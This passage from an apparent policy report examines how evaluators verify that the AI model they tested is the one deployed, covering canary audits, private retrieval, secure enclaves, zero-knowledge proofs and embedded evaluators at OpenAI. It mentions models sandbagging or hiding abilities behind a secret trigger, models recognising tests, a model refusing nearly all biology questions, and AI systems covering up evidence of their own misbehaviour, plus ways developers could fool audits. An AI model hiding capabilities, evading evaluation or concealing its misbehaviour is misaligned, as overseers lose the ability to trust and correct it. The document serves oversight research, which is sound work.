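Here *q* is the probability that a canary looks like any other question to the company. In an audit of 400 applicants, 200 from each group, a lender whose gap is 0.01 above the tolerance needs to change only two answers, because each change moves the gap by 1/200, or 0.005. With five canaries and *q* = 0.8, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%.

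Cheating is even easier when the groups are different sizes. If only 40 of the 400 applicants belonged to the smaller group, changing one of their answers would move the gap by 0.025, so the lender would need only one false answer.

### Concealing which answers count

In 2026 Godinot and colleagues proposed a protocol, R2esPIR, that prevents the company from choosing its false answers to suit the audited questions. It works in four steps:

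1. The auditor and the company agree on a large candidate set, such as 2,000 loan applications.
2. The company answers all of them privately and sends the auditor a digest, a short cryptographic summary that commits it to those answers.
3. The auditor secretly picks 400 of the applications and retrieves the answers without revealing which ones it picked.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from those 400 answers and checks any canaries among them.

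The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up a database entry without the owner learning which one. In a simplified example, the stored answers are 1, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the list (0, 0, 1) with each number encrypted. The company multiplies each stored answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, without decrypting anything. Only the auditor can decrypt the total, which is 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. The auditor also uses the digest to check that the company used the answers it had committed to.

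The cryptography takes little computation. In the researchers' measurements, the online part of a lookup took about a millisecond in a 128-kibibyte database, and 2,000 yes-or-no answers fill only 250 bytes. The larger burden is that the company has to answer five times as many questions.

The auditor could avoid the cryptography by asking to see all 2,000 answers, but the company may regard them as a trade secret. The company could instead commit to each answer separately and then reveal the 400 that the auditor names. This would also prevent tailoring, but the company would learn which questions the auditor had used, and could claim a technical fault if it disliked the selection. Private retrieval avoids both problems.

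### How many false answers a company needs

Godinot and colleagues' main theorem gives a number of changes that lets the company pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$m = \left\lceil \left(|d_C| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min} \right\rceil.$$

Here $d_C$ is the true gap in the candidate set, while $n_{\min}$ and $N_{\min}$ are the sizes of the smaller group in the audited sample and in the candidate set. The square root is a safety margin, because the company doesn't know which sample the auditor will draw.

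In the lending example, $n_{\min}$ is 200 and $N_{\min}$ is 1,000. For a 95% chance of passing, the margin is 0.209, so the lender needs (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000 changes, or 220 after rounding up. Five canaries would catch those changes about 37% of the time, compared with 2% in the ordinary audit.

The calculation works only if the tolerance is above about 0.21, because the lender has to get its gap below the tolerance by the full margin and a gap can't be smaller than zero. That tolerance is so lenient that a lender approving 60% of one group and 40% of the other would pass. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would require auditing about 3,500 applicants from each group.

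There is a more serious problem with the 37%. The paper describes the protocol as forcing a deceptive company to falsify many more answers, but the theorem shows only that 220 changes are enough for a 95% chance of passing. It doesn't show that the company needs that many. A normal approximation, with roughly half of all applicants approved, gives much lower numbers:

| Lender's chance of passing | False answers among 2,000 | Chance that five canaries catch it |
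|---|---|---|
| About 41% | 0 | 0% |
| About 50% | 10 | 2% |
| About 95% | about 80 | about 15% |
| At least 95%, guaranteed by the theorem | 220 | 37% |

The lender has a 41% chance of passing without any cheating, because 400 applicants are too few to measure an excess of 0.01 reliably. If it accepts roughly even odds of passing, it needs ten changes. Ten in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400, so the canaries are no more likely to expose the lender than in the ordinary audit.

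Concealment still helps, because that 2% risk guarantees the lender a pass in the ordinary audit but gives it only an even chance here. How much this deters the lender depends on what happens if it fails. A lender that can apply again may accept even odds, but one that would lose its licence will want a much better chance and will have to falsify more answers to get it.

### Results on three datasets

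Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets. One covers credit-card defaults, and another, COMPAS, covers criminal reoffending. The third, HateDay, contains posts from a single day on Twitter for testing hate-speech detection. In each case the company tries to hide half of its gap and wants an 80% chance of passing. With 50 canaries, the calculated results are:

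| Dataset and groups | True gap | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, R2esPIR | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, R2esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Credit cards, education | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 14.8% | 27.2% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 0.009 | 14 | 56 | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| Credit cards, age | 0.027 | 34 | 134 | 18.3% | 32.9% |
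| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection roughly doubles in most rows, largely because of the set-up. In all seven rows the theorem's safety margin is larger than the tolerance, so no number of false answers could meet its condition. The researchers instead assume that the company removes its entire gap. This requires falsifying twice the proportion of answers that removing half the gap would, which accounts for the doubling.

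A real company would probably give fewer false answers. For COMPAS and race, the normal approximation suggests that about 94, rather than 156, would give the company its 80% chance of passing. The canaries would then catch it about 75% of the time, which is better than the ordinary audit's 68% but well below 90%.

The result is weakest on HateDay. The gap is tiny and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the candidate set, so the company has to falsify only 26 of 36,450 answers. An auditor would need about 1,200 canaries for a 50% chance of catching one of the false answers.

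The calculations also assume that the auditor knows what the model would honestly have answered. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the canaries' answers from crowdworkers or from the company's public service. Even correct answers from crowdworkers can differ from the model's honest ones. The COMPAS model in the race test is right only 67% of the time, so it would disagree with about 16 of 50 perfectly labelled canaries without any cheating. An auditor who treated each disagreement as proof of cheating would accuse even an honest company. Answers from the public service avoid this problem if the model is already public and the company doesn't recognise the auditor there either.

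### Free-text answers and agent tasks

Safety evaluators mostly work with free text. A developer could commit to one written reply per question, and the evaluator could grade the retrieved replies as right or wrong. But replies vary, so one failed canary would no longer prove anything.

Suppose an honest model gets each of 50 canaries right 95% of the time. To keep false accusations below 5%, the evaluator can't accuse the developer unless at least six canaries fail. If the developer falsifies 5% of the replies, with *q* still at 0.8, the evaluator catches the developer about 28% of the time. That would rise to 87% if the honest model never failed a canary. A developer who falsifies 30% of the replies gets caught more than 99% of the time in both cases. Canaries are therefore most useful when the developer has to falsify many replies. They help less when a model scores just above a danger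 threshold, because a few wrong answers will bring it below, much as in HateDay.

Good canaries are also harder to find for capability tests. The evaluator may know the right answer to a difficult virology question, but not whether the new model can answer it correctly, so a wrong answer could be genuine. The evaluator could use questions that the developer's previous model answered reliably, since a stronger successor should get them right too. But the developer can work out which questions those are. It could give the model's real answers to them and falsify only the answers that show new abilities, which the evaluator most needs to see.

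R2esPIR also hides only which questions count, so the developer still knows that the whole candidate set belongs to a test. The developer could answer every question with a copy of the model whose biology skills had been weakened, and the evaluator would get that copy's answers whichever questions it picked. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a company can still alter its answers across the whole set. They describe a stronger design in which the auditor sends encrypted questions to a model the company has committed to, but running a model on encrypted data is slow and often requires changing the model.

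Long agent tasks fit the protocol even less well. Few such tasks exist, so the evaluator has few others to hide the real test among. They also use many tokens. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated corporate network can use up to a billion, and hiding them among 50 attempts would take up to five billion. The developer would also have to run the tasks itself to answer them privately, so the evaluator would have to hand over its test environments. The developer could then train its next model on them.

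For long tasks, evaluators would probably do better to keep running the environment themselves and make it look like real work. Realistic tasks may also be harder for the model itself to recognise as tests. In *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested*, Drew describes such recognition as a growing problem.

### Testing through ordinary accounts

A simpler way to hide a test is to open a customer account without identifying the evaluator. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis does this routinely when it measures the speed of commercial model services. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, it tests from its main account and from independent accounts that it sets up and uses as any developer would. If identical requests get materially different results, it investigates.

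Artificial Analysis's terms forbid providers to identify its traffic by account, internet address, content or pattern of use and then serve it differently. They also forbid giving the firm a different model or numerical precision from the one they offer the public. If the firm reasonably suspects a breach, it may retest from an ordinary account and publish the result, remove the provider from its rankings, or announce what the provider did. It doesn't have to prove intent, and a provider never knows which customers are testers.

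Safety evaluators could do the same after release by sending identical prompts from their official account and from several ordinary ones, then running an identity test such as Gao and colleagues' with the ordinary accounts as the reference. A mismatch would show that the official account gets different treatment.

For dangerous subjects, the main obstacle is that an ordinary account comes with all the public safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published in the newsletter The Batch in June 2026, cites a report by the testing firm Vals AI that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. An evaluator can't avoid these safeguards anonymously, because only vetted customers get the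 less restricted versions, such as Mythos 5.1.

Testing through a public service also puts the questions in the developer's logs. ARC Prize requires the companies it tests to agree not to retain its semi-private questions. Anthropic kept Fable 5's prompts and answers for 30 days, so ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on that model. ARC Prize published semi-private scores for a later Anthropic model in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so such agreements are evidently possible. But an evaluator has to identify itself to make one, and then can no longer test as an ordinary customer.

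Before release, a model has no ordinary customers whose queries could hide an evaluator's questions. The nearest substitute is early-access partners, such as the Anthropic partners that had Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A partner could mix the evaluator's questions into its own work and compare the answers with those the evaluator received directly. The partner's contract would have to allow this, and the developer would have to accept it without knowing which partner was involved or when.

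## Proving which model ran with cryptography and secure hardware

With hidden questions and statistical identity tests, the evaluator has to infer which model answered. People who favour technical proof would instead require the developer to supply evidence that others can check, showing which weights produced an answer.

The three main tools are commitments, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, and they work best in combination. In one example, a developer finishes a checkpoint on 1 March, an evaluator tests it that month, and in May a customer wants to know whether the same checkpoint is answering her questions.

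### Committing to the weights

A commitment is a short value that ties its publisher to one exact file without revealing the file. For example, a developer might run a model's weights through the hash function SHA-256 on 1 March and publish the 256-bit hash in its disclosure. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A Merkle tree lets the developer reveal part of the file without revealing the rest. The developer cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, and then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. To show that a block belongs to the file, the developer reveals the block and one neighbouring hash at each level. For a file of about a billion blocks, the developer reveals 30 hashes.

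The commitment proves to anyone who can later inspect the weights that the developer had fixed them by 1 March. That person has to trust only the hash function and the date, so the developer should post the hash in a public log. Computing the hash takes little more work than reading the file once. But the server could still have been running a different model in both March and May.

### Testing inside an enclave

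A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip holds a signing key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. It uses the key to sign a report, called a hardware attestation, of what software the enclave has loaded.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around this. Applied to the March checkpoint, it works as follows:

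1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a report covering both.
2. The developer and the evaluator check the report. The developer then uploads the encrypted weights, and the evaluator uploads encrypted questions and grading code. Neither sees the other's files.
3. The enclave hashes the weights, runs the test and produces a signed record that ties the result to the weights, code and questions. The record goes into a public log.
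4. In May, the developer serves customers from another enclave, which stops if the hash of its weights differs from the one in the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

If the hash in the record also matches the one from 1 March, both the evaluator and the customer know they had the committed checkpoint. This last check also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong file. Because the developer never sees the questions, it can't train on them or prepare special answers.

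In this design, the enclave releases only one aggregate result. That is enough for a multiple-choice benchmark, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs to read the answers to tell a refusal from a wrong answer. The enclave could release the transcripts to the evaluator, who already sees them in most evaluations.

The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips that normally run large models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, while a GPU produced 202. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that leaves out the cost of the enclave itself. At their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU.

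Memory limits also forced them to round the weights to four bits. The rounded copy scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for a 16-bit copy on the GPU, though the GPU run also allowed longer inputs. Their protocol lets an enclave do the rounding and certify which full model the copy came from, so that the developer can deploy the full model and cite the audit. Even with a true certificate, the customer could be using a more capable model than the one the evaluator tested.

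Enclaves that include a GPU avoid most of the slowdown. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 with and without an enclave. The enclave reduced throughput by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once. The wait for the first token rose by 9% with one request and 16% with 64. Those results are for a model that fits on a single GPU. The largest models need several, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that GPU enclaves couldn't yet span more than one.

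Anyone relying on an attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack. Researchers have broken enclaves by observing side effects of their encryption and by tampering with memory. These attacks are a greater concern here than in ordinary cloud computing because the developer may have the machine in its own building. The parties could repeat the audit on chips from several manufacturers, but then a flaw in any one of them could leak the weights. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

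The idea of using enclaves for outside evaluation predates these measurements. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work by Trask and colleagues and note that it still required all parties to be online at the same time. In January 2026, they thought such tools would probably have to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone could rely on them at scale.

### Proving a single answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets evaluators rely on mathematics instead of trusting a chip. The developer proves that it knows weights that match the commitment and produce a given answer from a given prompt, without revealing the weights. South et al. and Waiwitlikhit et al. proposed such proofs for auditing in 2024, when they were far too slow for large models.

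The proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices. Suppose the developer claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry should be 50. The checker picks a random vector, say (2, 3), and multiplies both sides by it. The left side gives (104, 236) and the right side gives (104, 239), so the claim is false. The check would miss the error only if the vector's second number were zero, which has about a one in two billion chance if the checker picks from about two billion numbers. For large matrices, this check takes far less computation than redoing the full multiplication.

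Real systems extend the idea to every step of the model. The developer first commits to the intermediate values and then derives the random numbers by hashing those commitments, so it can't choose the numbers to its advantage. It also masks the values it reveals to keep the weights secret.

In November 2026, Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators released FlashProve, a research prototype that produces such proofs. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the model in the LMArena dispute. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure for an earlier system, VerInf, on the same model.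 In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the older zkLLM.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | not reported | not reported |
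| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |

These figures allow only a rough comparison because model sizes, versions and hardware differ, a caveat that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) makes about its own comparison with zkLLM. Even so, FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens a second is more than 5,000 times VerInf's. FlashProve still uses 72 to 94 times the GPU time of processing the same text normally. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own inference engine and doesn't hide the weights completely. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

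Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check a FlashProve proof without a GPU. They have to trust standard cryptographic assumptions and the checking software. The team used Lean, a tool for machine-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol sound, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

### What the proofs cover

By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the model's top choice after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and that a truncated reply passes as a complete one. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the decision to stop.

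A more basic problem is that both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic, while ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies with the hardware and the batch. According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit floating-point model chose different top tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, even the lower rate would give a 100-token reply less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching at every position. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top choice throughout.

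The customer in May therefore couldn't treat a failed proof as evidence of substitution, because an honest developer's replies would fail too. The developer could solve this by serving the integer model, but the evaluator should then test that model as well, because it differs slightly from the 16-bit model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer model's top choice matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions, though Solberg found that integer versions of two newer Qwen models lost at most 1.7 points on two standard benchmarks.

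Song, an independent researcher, instead checks the floating-point calculation as it ran and allows for rounding. The proof covers only a random sample of the work. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, a sample of *k* pieces misses all of it with probability (1 − σ)^*k*. A developer can also keep trying until it gets a lucky sample. To keep its chance of success over *Q* attempts below ε, the sample must satisfy

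$$Q(1-\sigma)^k \leq \varepsilon.$$

For 2⁶⁴ attempts, a limit of 2⁻⁴⁰ and σ = 0.5, this requires 104 pieces. Song takes 105 from each of three groups. At σ = 0.1, the number rises to 691 per group, and proving takes 6.6 times as much work.

The default setting is designed to catch a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, and it accepts replies in which just under half of the work is wrong. A developer could probably suppress one skill by altering a few layers and stay under that limit. Evaluators would therefore need a much stricter setting. Song has demonstrated complete proofs only on small models, and one for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 took 450 seconds on a GPU.

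Proving only some replies would make any of these systems more affordable. Suppose a developer sends 10% of requests to a substitute, and customers demand proof of one reply in a thousand, chosen after they receive it. At FlashProve's overhead, this would add about 7% to the GPU time for processing the text. Each reply would have a one-in-10,000 chance of exposing the developer, so over 50,000 replies the chance of exposure would be

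$$1-(1-0.0001)^{50{,}000} \approx 99.3\%.$$

Statistical identity tests often struggle with substitution at this rate. But the calculation assumes that honest replies always pass.

These proofs are currently poorly suited to long agent tests. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) proved one coding-assistant run in about 100 seconds, but a single attempt at AISI's simulated corporate network can use 100 million tokens. At 110 tokens a second, proving such an attempt would take ten and a half days, even without FlashProve's 1,024-token limit. In the example, it makes more sense to use the enclave for the evaluator's tests in March and zero-knowledge proofs for the customer's occasional checks in May.

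### A registry of audited models

The evaluator's record and the customer's proof must refer to the same weights, but they identify the weights differently. The enclave calculates an ordinary hash of a file, while FlashProve uses a special commitment to an integer version of the model. To link them, the enclave could convert the weights to integers itself, calculate both values and include them in its signed record.

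The customer then needs somewhere to look up the record. Playtech's *Anthropic dezvoltă FlashProve, un sistem care poate demonstra ce model AI a*, citing TechCrunch, notes that AI companies would have to publish a fingerprint for every model they release. A public registry could list each fingerprint with the date, tests, results and any later withdrawal. Everyone would see the same entry, so the developer couldn't give one fingerprint to the evaluator and another to customers.

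Without this lookup, a valid proof can still mislead. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe a provider that advertises a large model but fills its architecture with a small one. Some layers pass their input through unchanged, and wide layers use only a fraction of their width. The provider commits to these weights and can then produce valid proofs at the small model's cost, because the proofs show only that the answer came from the committed weights. A customer who compared the commitment with the evaluator's record would at least know that the evaluator had tested the same hollow model. *NanoZK* (2026) makes this comparison an explicit step, in which the checker matches the commitment to the announced model.

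No such registry is expected for Anthropic's models. The company has announced no plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services, and the code repository describes the software as an unmaintained research artifact. Cai and colleagues think the main barrier to attested enclaves is also getting providers to adopt them.

### Prompts, classifiers, routing and updates

A commitment to the weights does not cover anything else that affects an answer. If the developer changes the system prompt or removes a classifier in May, the customer's proof can still show that the March weights produced the answer, but the evaluator's results may no longer apply.

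The developer could commit to each part and combine the hashes:

$$h = H(h_{\text{weights}} \,\|\, h_{\text{prompt}} \,\|\, h_{\text{classifiers}} \,\|\, h_{\text{router}} \,\|\, h_{\text{settings}}).$$

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining the values end to end. If the registry also listed the separate hashes, a customer could see which part had changed. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would have the same hash for the weights but different hashes for the classifiers. The developer should add random data to a secret prompt before hashing it, because outsiders could otherwise check guesses at the prompt against the hash.

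Someone still has to show that the server used all the listed parts. An enclave can do this if its attested software includes the router and checks the hash of each part as it loads. Showing this with zero-knowledge proofs takes more work. Song's commitment covers hidden prompts and the reasoning budget, but it covers external classifiers only if the provider commits to them separately.

The developer also can't prove that an answer came from Fable's weights if it routed the request to Opus 4.8, as it openly does for some subjects. An honest developer would list Opus 4.8 as an authorised fallback and prove to the customer which model answered. The evaluator would still have to test both models and the rule for switching between them.

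A proof also covers only the service that provides it. It doesn't rule out a stronger model elsewhere at the developer, and staff who use such a model internally may have no reason to ask for proof.

Frequent updates are a problem even when everyone is honest. If the developer updates the weights every week, the hash changes every week, whether the update makes a minor fix or teaches the model virology. An evaluation that takes 20 business days would end about four versions out of date. The developer can make a new commitment in under an hour, but evaluators can't repeat a month of expert testing that quickly.

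One solution is to keep serving the audited version until the evaluator has tested its replacement. Another is to have an enclave rerun a fixed set of automated tests on every update and add the results to the registry. An update that sharply changed the scores would need a new evaluation. Other updates would carry a label such as "derived from the March checkpoint, automated tests only". The second approach would miss new abilities that the automated tests didn't cover, but customers would know which versions had received a full evaluation.

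### Identity and ability

The main objection to technical proof is that an evaluator can confirm which model ran and still miss what it can do. Suppose the developer had trained the March checkpoint to fail biology tests unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. The developer could commit to that checkpoint, the evaluator could test it in an enclave, and the customer could receive the same weights. Every hash would match, but the evaluator would have missed the model's ability in biology. The same would happen if the model underperformed without being trained to. Song explicitly excludes a related case, in which the model itself cuts its reasoning short.

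Supporters can reply that proof of identity still rules out one explanation. If the customer finds in May that the model can do something it failed to do in March, they know the developer didn't swap the weights. The cause must be the prompt, the safeguards, the harness, chance or the model's underperformance in the test. If the registry also records the configuration, the customer can rule out more of these causes.

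Proof also makes some contradictions hard to deny. Suppose the developer gave a written assurance that it had released the March checkpoint, but a signed report from the May server shows a different hash. The customer can give both documents to a regulator, who can see the conflict without a whistleblower or a statistical argument. If the developer has to keep the committed weights, the evaluator can also test the same checkpoint again when better methods for finding hidden abilities appear.

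This reply is convincing, but it means that proof of identity can only aid capability testing, not replace it. Enclaves could help with that testing more directly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that privacy-preserving tools might support white-box access, which would let an evaluator's code examine or retrain the weights without giving the evaluator a copy. The evaluator could then look for suppressed abilities in the same checkpoint whose identity the enclave had confirmed.

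## Placing evaluators inside the company

Technical proof can show which checkpoint produced an answer, but someone has to see the training records to find out how the developer made that checkpoint. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to its internal models, records and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to host such evaluators, and both have since started, on quite different terms.

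### What evaluators miss from outside

METR argued in January 2025 that a model can already be dangerous while only the developer's staff are using it, which is part of the case for placing evaluators inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Those tests happen sooner than a test of the final version, but evaluators learn little from them about what staff do with the model or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

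METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) therefore set out a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. METR now proposes that these assessments cover how far AI is speeding up a company's own research, whether its internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and what its internal incidents reveal about its models. METR also wants to examine whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misbehaviour. A developer could suppress this evidence unintentionally, and an evaluator who saw only the finished model would find it well behaved.

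Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. Apollo also argues separately for outside reviews of training runs. It concedes that developers know far more about their own runs than outsiders could learn, but says that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers, takes different skills from building models, and that one outside team could use those skills at several companies. Apollo says this works only if such reviews become normal practice.

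Neither organisation is mainly concerned with altered versions. But an evaluator with real freedom inside a company could investigate one quite directly. Suppose she tested a supplied version in June, found that it knew surprisingly little biology, and joined the company in July. She could:

1. Use the server logs to find which file of weights answered her questions in June, and compare its hash with that of the deployed version.
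2. Trace both files back through the training records to the point where they diverged.
3. Read the training data and instructions for everything that happened after that point.
4. Run both files on the same prompts, on the company's machines.
5. Ask the engineers who made the June version what its last round of training was for.

Running the model files side by side would give an evaluator inside the company the trusted reference that output comparison usually lacks. Reading the training data could also show whether a difference between the models came from a deliberate handicap or from ordinary training.

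All of this depends on the developer's records being complete and accurate. A dishonest developer could leave out a training run, though it would have to explain the computing time that run used. Even an honest developer's records may be wrong. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and it wants developers to protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

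### The METR and Redwood pilot

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tried out embedded evaluation at OpenAI. Each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The period contains 16 weekdays, so they had about 32 working days between them.

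The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently tell readers about redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, citing CNBC, reports that they never intended the pilot to give the public a full view of the monitoring system.

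Someone with this access might have been able to look up which model an outside evaluator's account reached, but that wasn't the purpose of the pilot. The two researchers, who spent three weeks inside the company, did encounter a gap between the tested and deployed versions of the monitoring system itself. They assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI later told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so they had to rely on the company's account of what was running after they left.

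GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. An evaluator who was still at the company in September could have checked the patches. An evaluator who stays could also check whether the model has changed, since a developer can replace a checkpoint the day after an evaluator leaves.

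### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length in his newsletter, thezvi. They describe the following work:

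| Organisation | Task | Models and records | Length or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints, recorded attempts at tasks and monitoring records from one training run | Only OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
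| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs using models' internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

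In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the successful ones. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

OpenAI said the programme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed with Anthropic and other companies in late September. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the signatories committed to independent external auditors. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". The accord is voluntary, and under either description a company could keep its commitment without letting an auditor check which model it gave to other evaluators.

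### Choosing the models and records

Apollo's agreement covers the kinds of material that could help it find an altered version. A record of interventions in training might show that someone had trained a copy to avoid biology, and the training data would show how. Apollo has also tested OpenAI's models from outside, including GPT-5, so it may have earlier results to compare with new ones.

Apollo gets only "selected" models and "relevant" data. Suppose OpenAI had carried out 300 rounds of fine-tuning, one of which had produced a weakened copy. If Apollo picked 30 rounds at random, it would have a 10% chance of including the right one, and it would have no chance if a dishonest developer picked them. Because even a random sample would probably miss the weakened copy, Apollo would need the right to name the exact file it had tested and ask for that file's history.

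METR has more freedom, but only within the chosen training run. OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities there and will be able to sample from checkpoints and run its own experiments. If OpenAI made a weakened copy through separate fine-tuning after the run, METR could miss that training completely. But it might notice that a checkpoint from the run could do something the supplied version apparently couldn't, which would be a good reason to ask what had happened in between.

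Transluce might notice if a model failed to reproduce the results in OpenAI's own documents. But according to Mowshowitz, it won't be able to share results about internal-only models with the public. Those would include a stronger model that only staff could use. Goodfire might see something odd in a model's internals while helping to debug it, but it would probably first tell the OpenAI researchers it was working with.

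None of the four has been publicly assigned to confirm that outside evaluators received the version OpenAI said it gave them. OpenAI could add this task with little effort. On release day, an embedded evaluator could compare the hash in OpenAI's disclosure with the hashes of the tested and deployed files, check the prompt and classifier settings for both, and publish a sentence saying whether they matched.

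### Approved interviewees

OpenAI also largely controls who takes part. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the source for these restrictions on Apollo's work is Apollo's own announcement.

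If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Free choice of interviewees would help less than it might seem if the evaluator chose at random. If *m* of a company's *N* technical staff know about an altered version and the evaluator interviews *k* of them, the chance of meeting at least one who knows is

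$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

If five of a company's 300 staff know that a model was altered, an evaluator who interviews 20 staff at random has about a 29% chance of speaking to at least one of them. She would have a much better chance if she found a suspicious training run and asked to interview the person who started it. OpenAI's terms allow her to ask, but a dishonest developer could refuse, or offer a colleague who knew nothing about the run.

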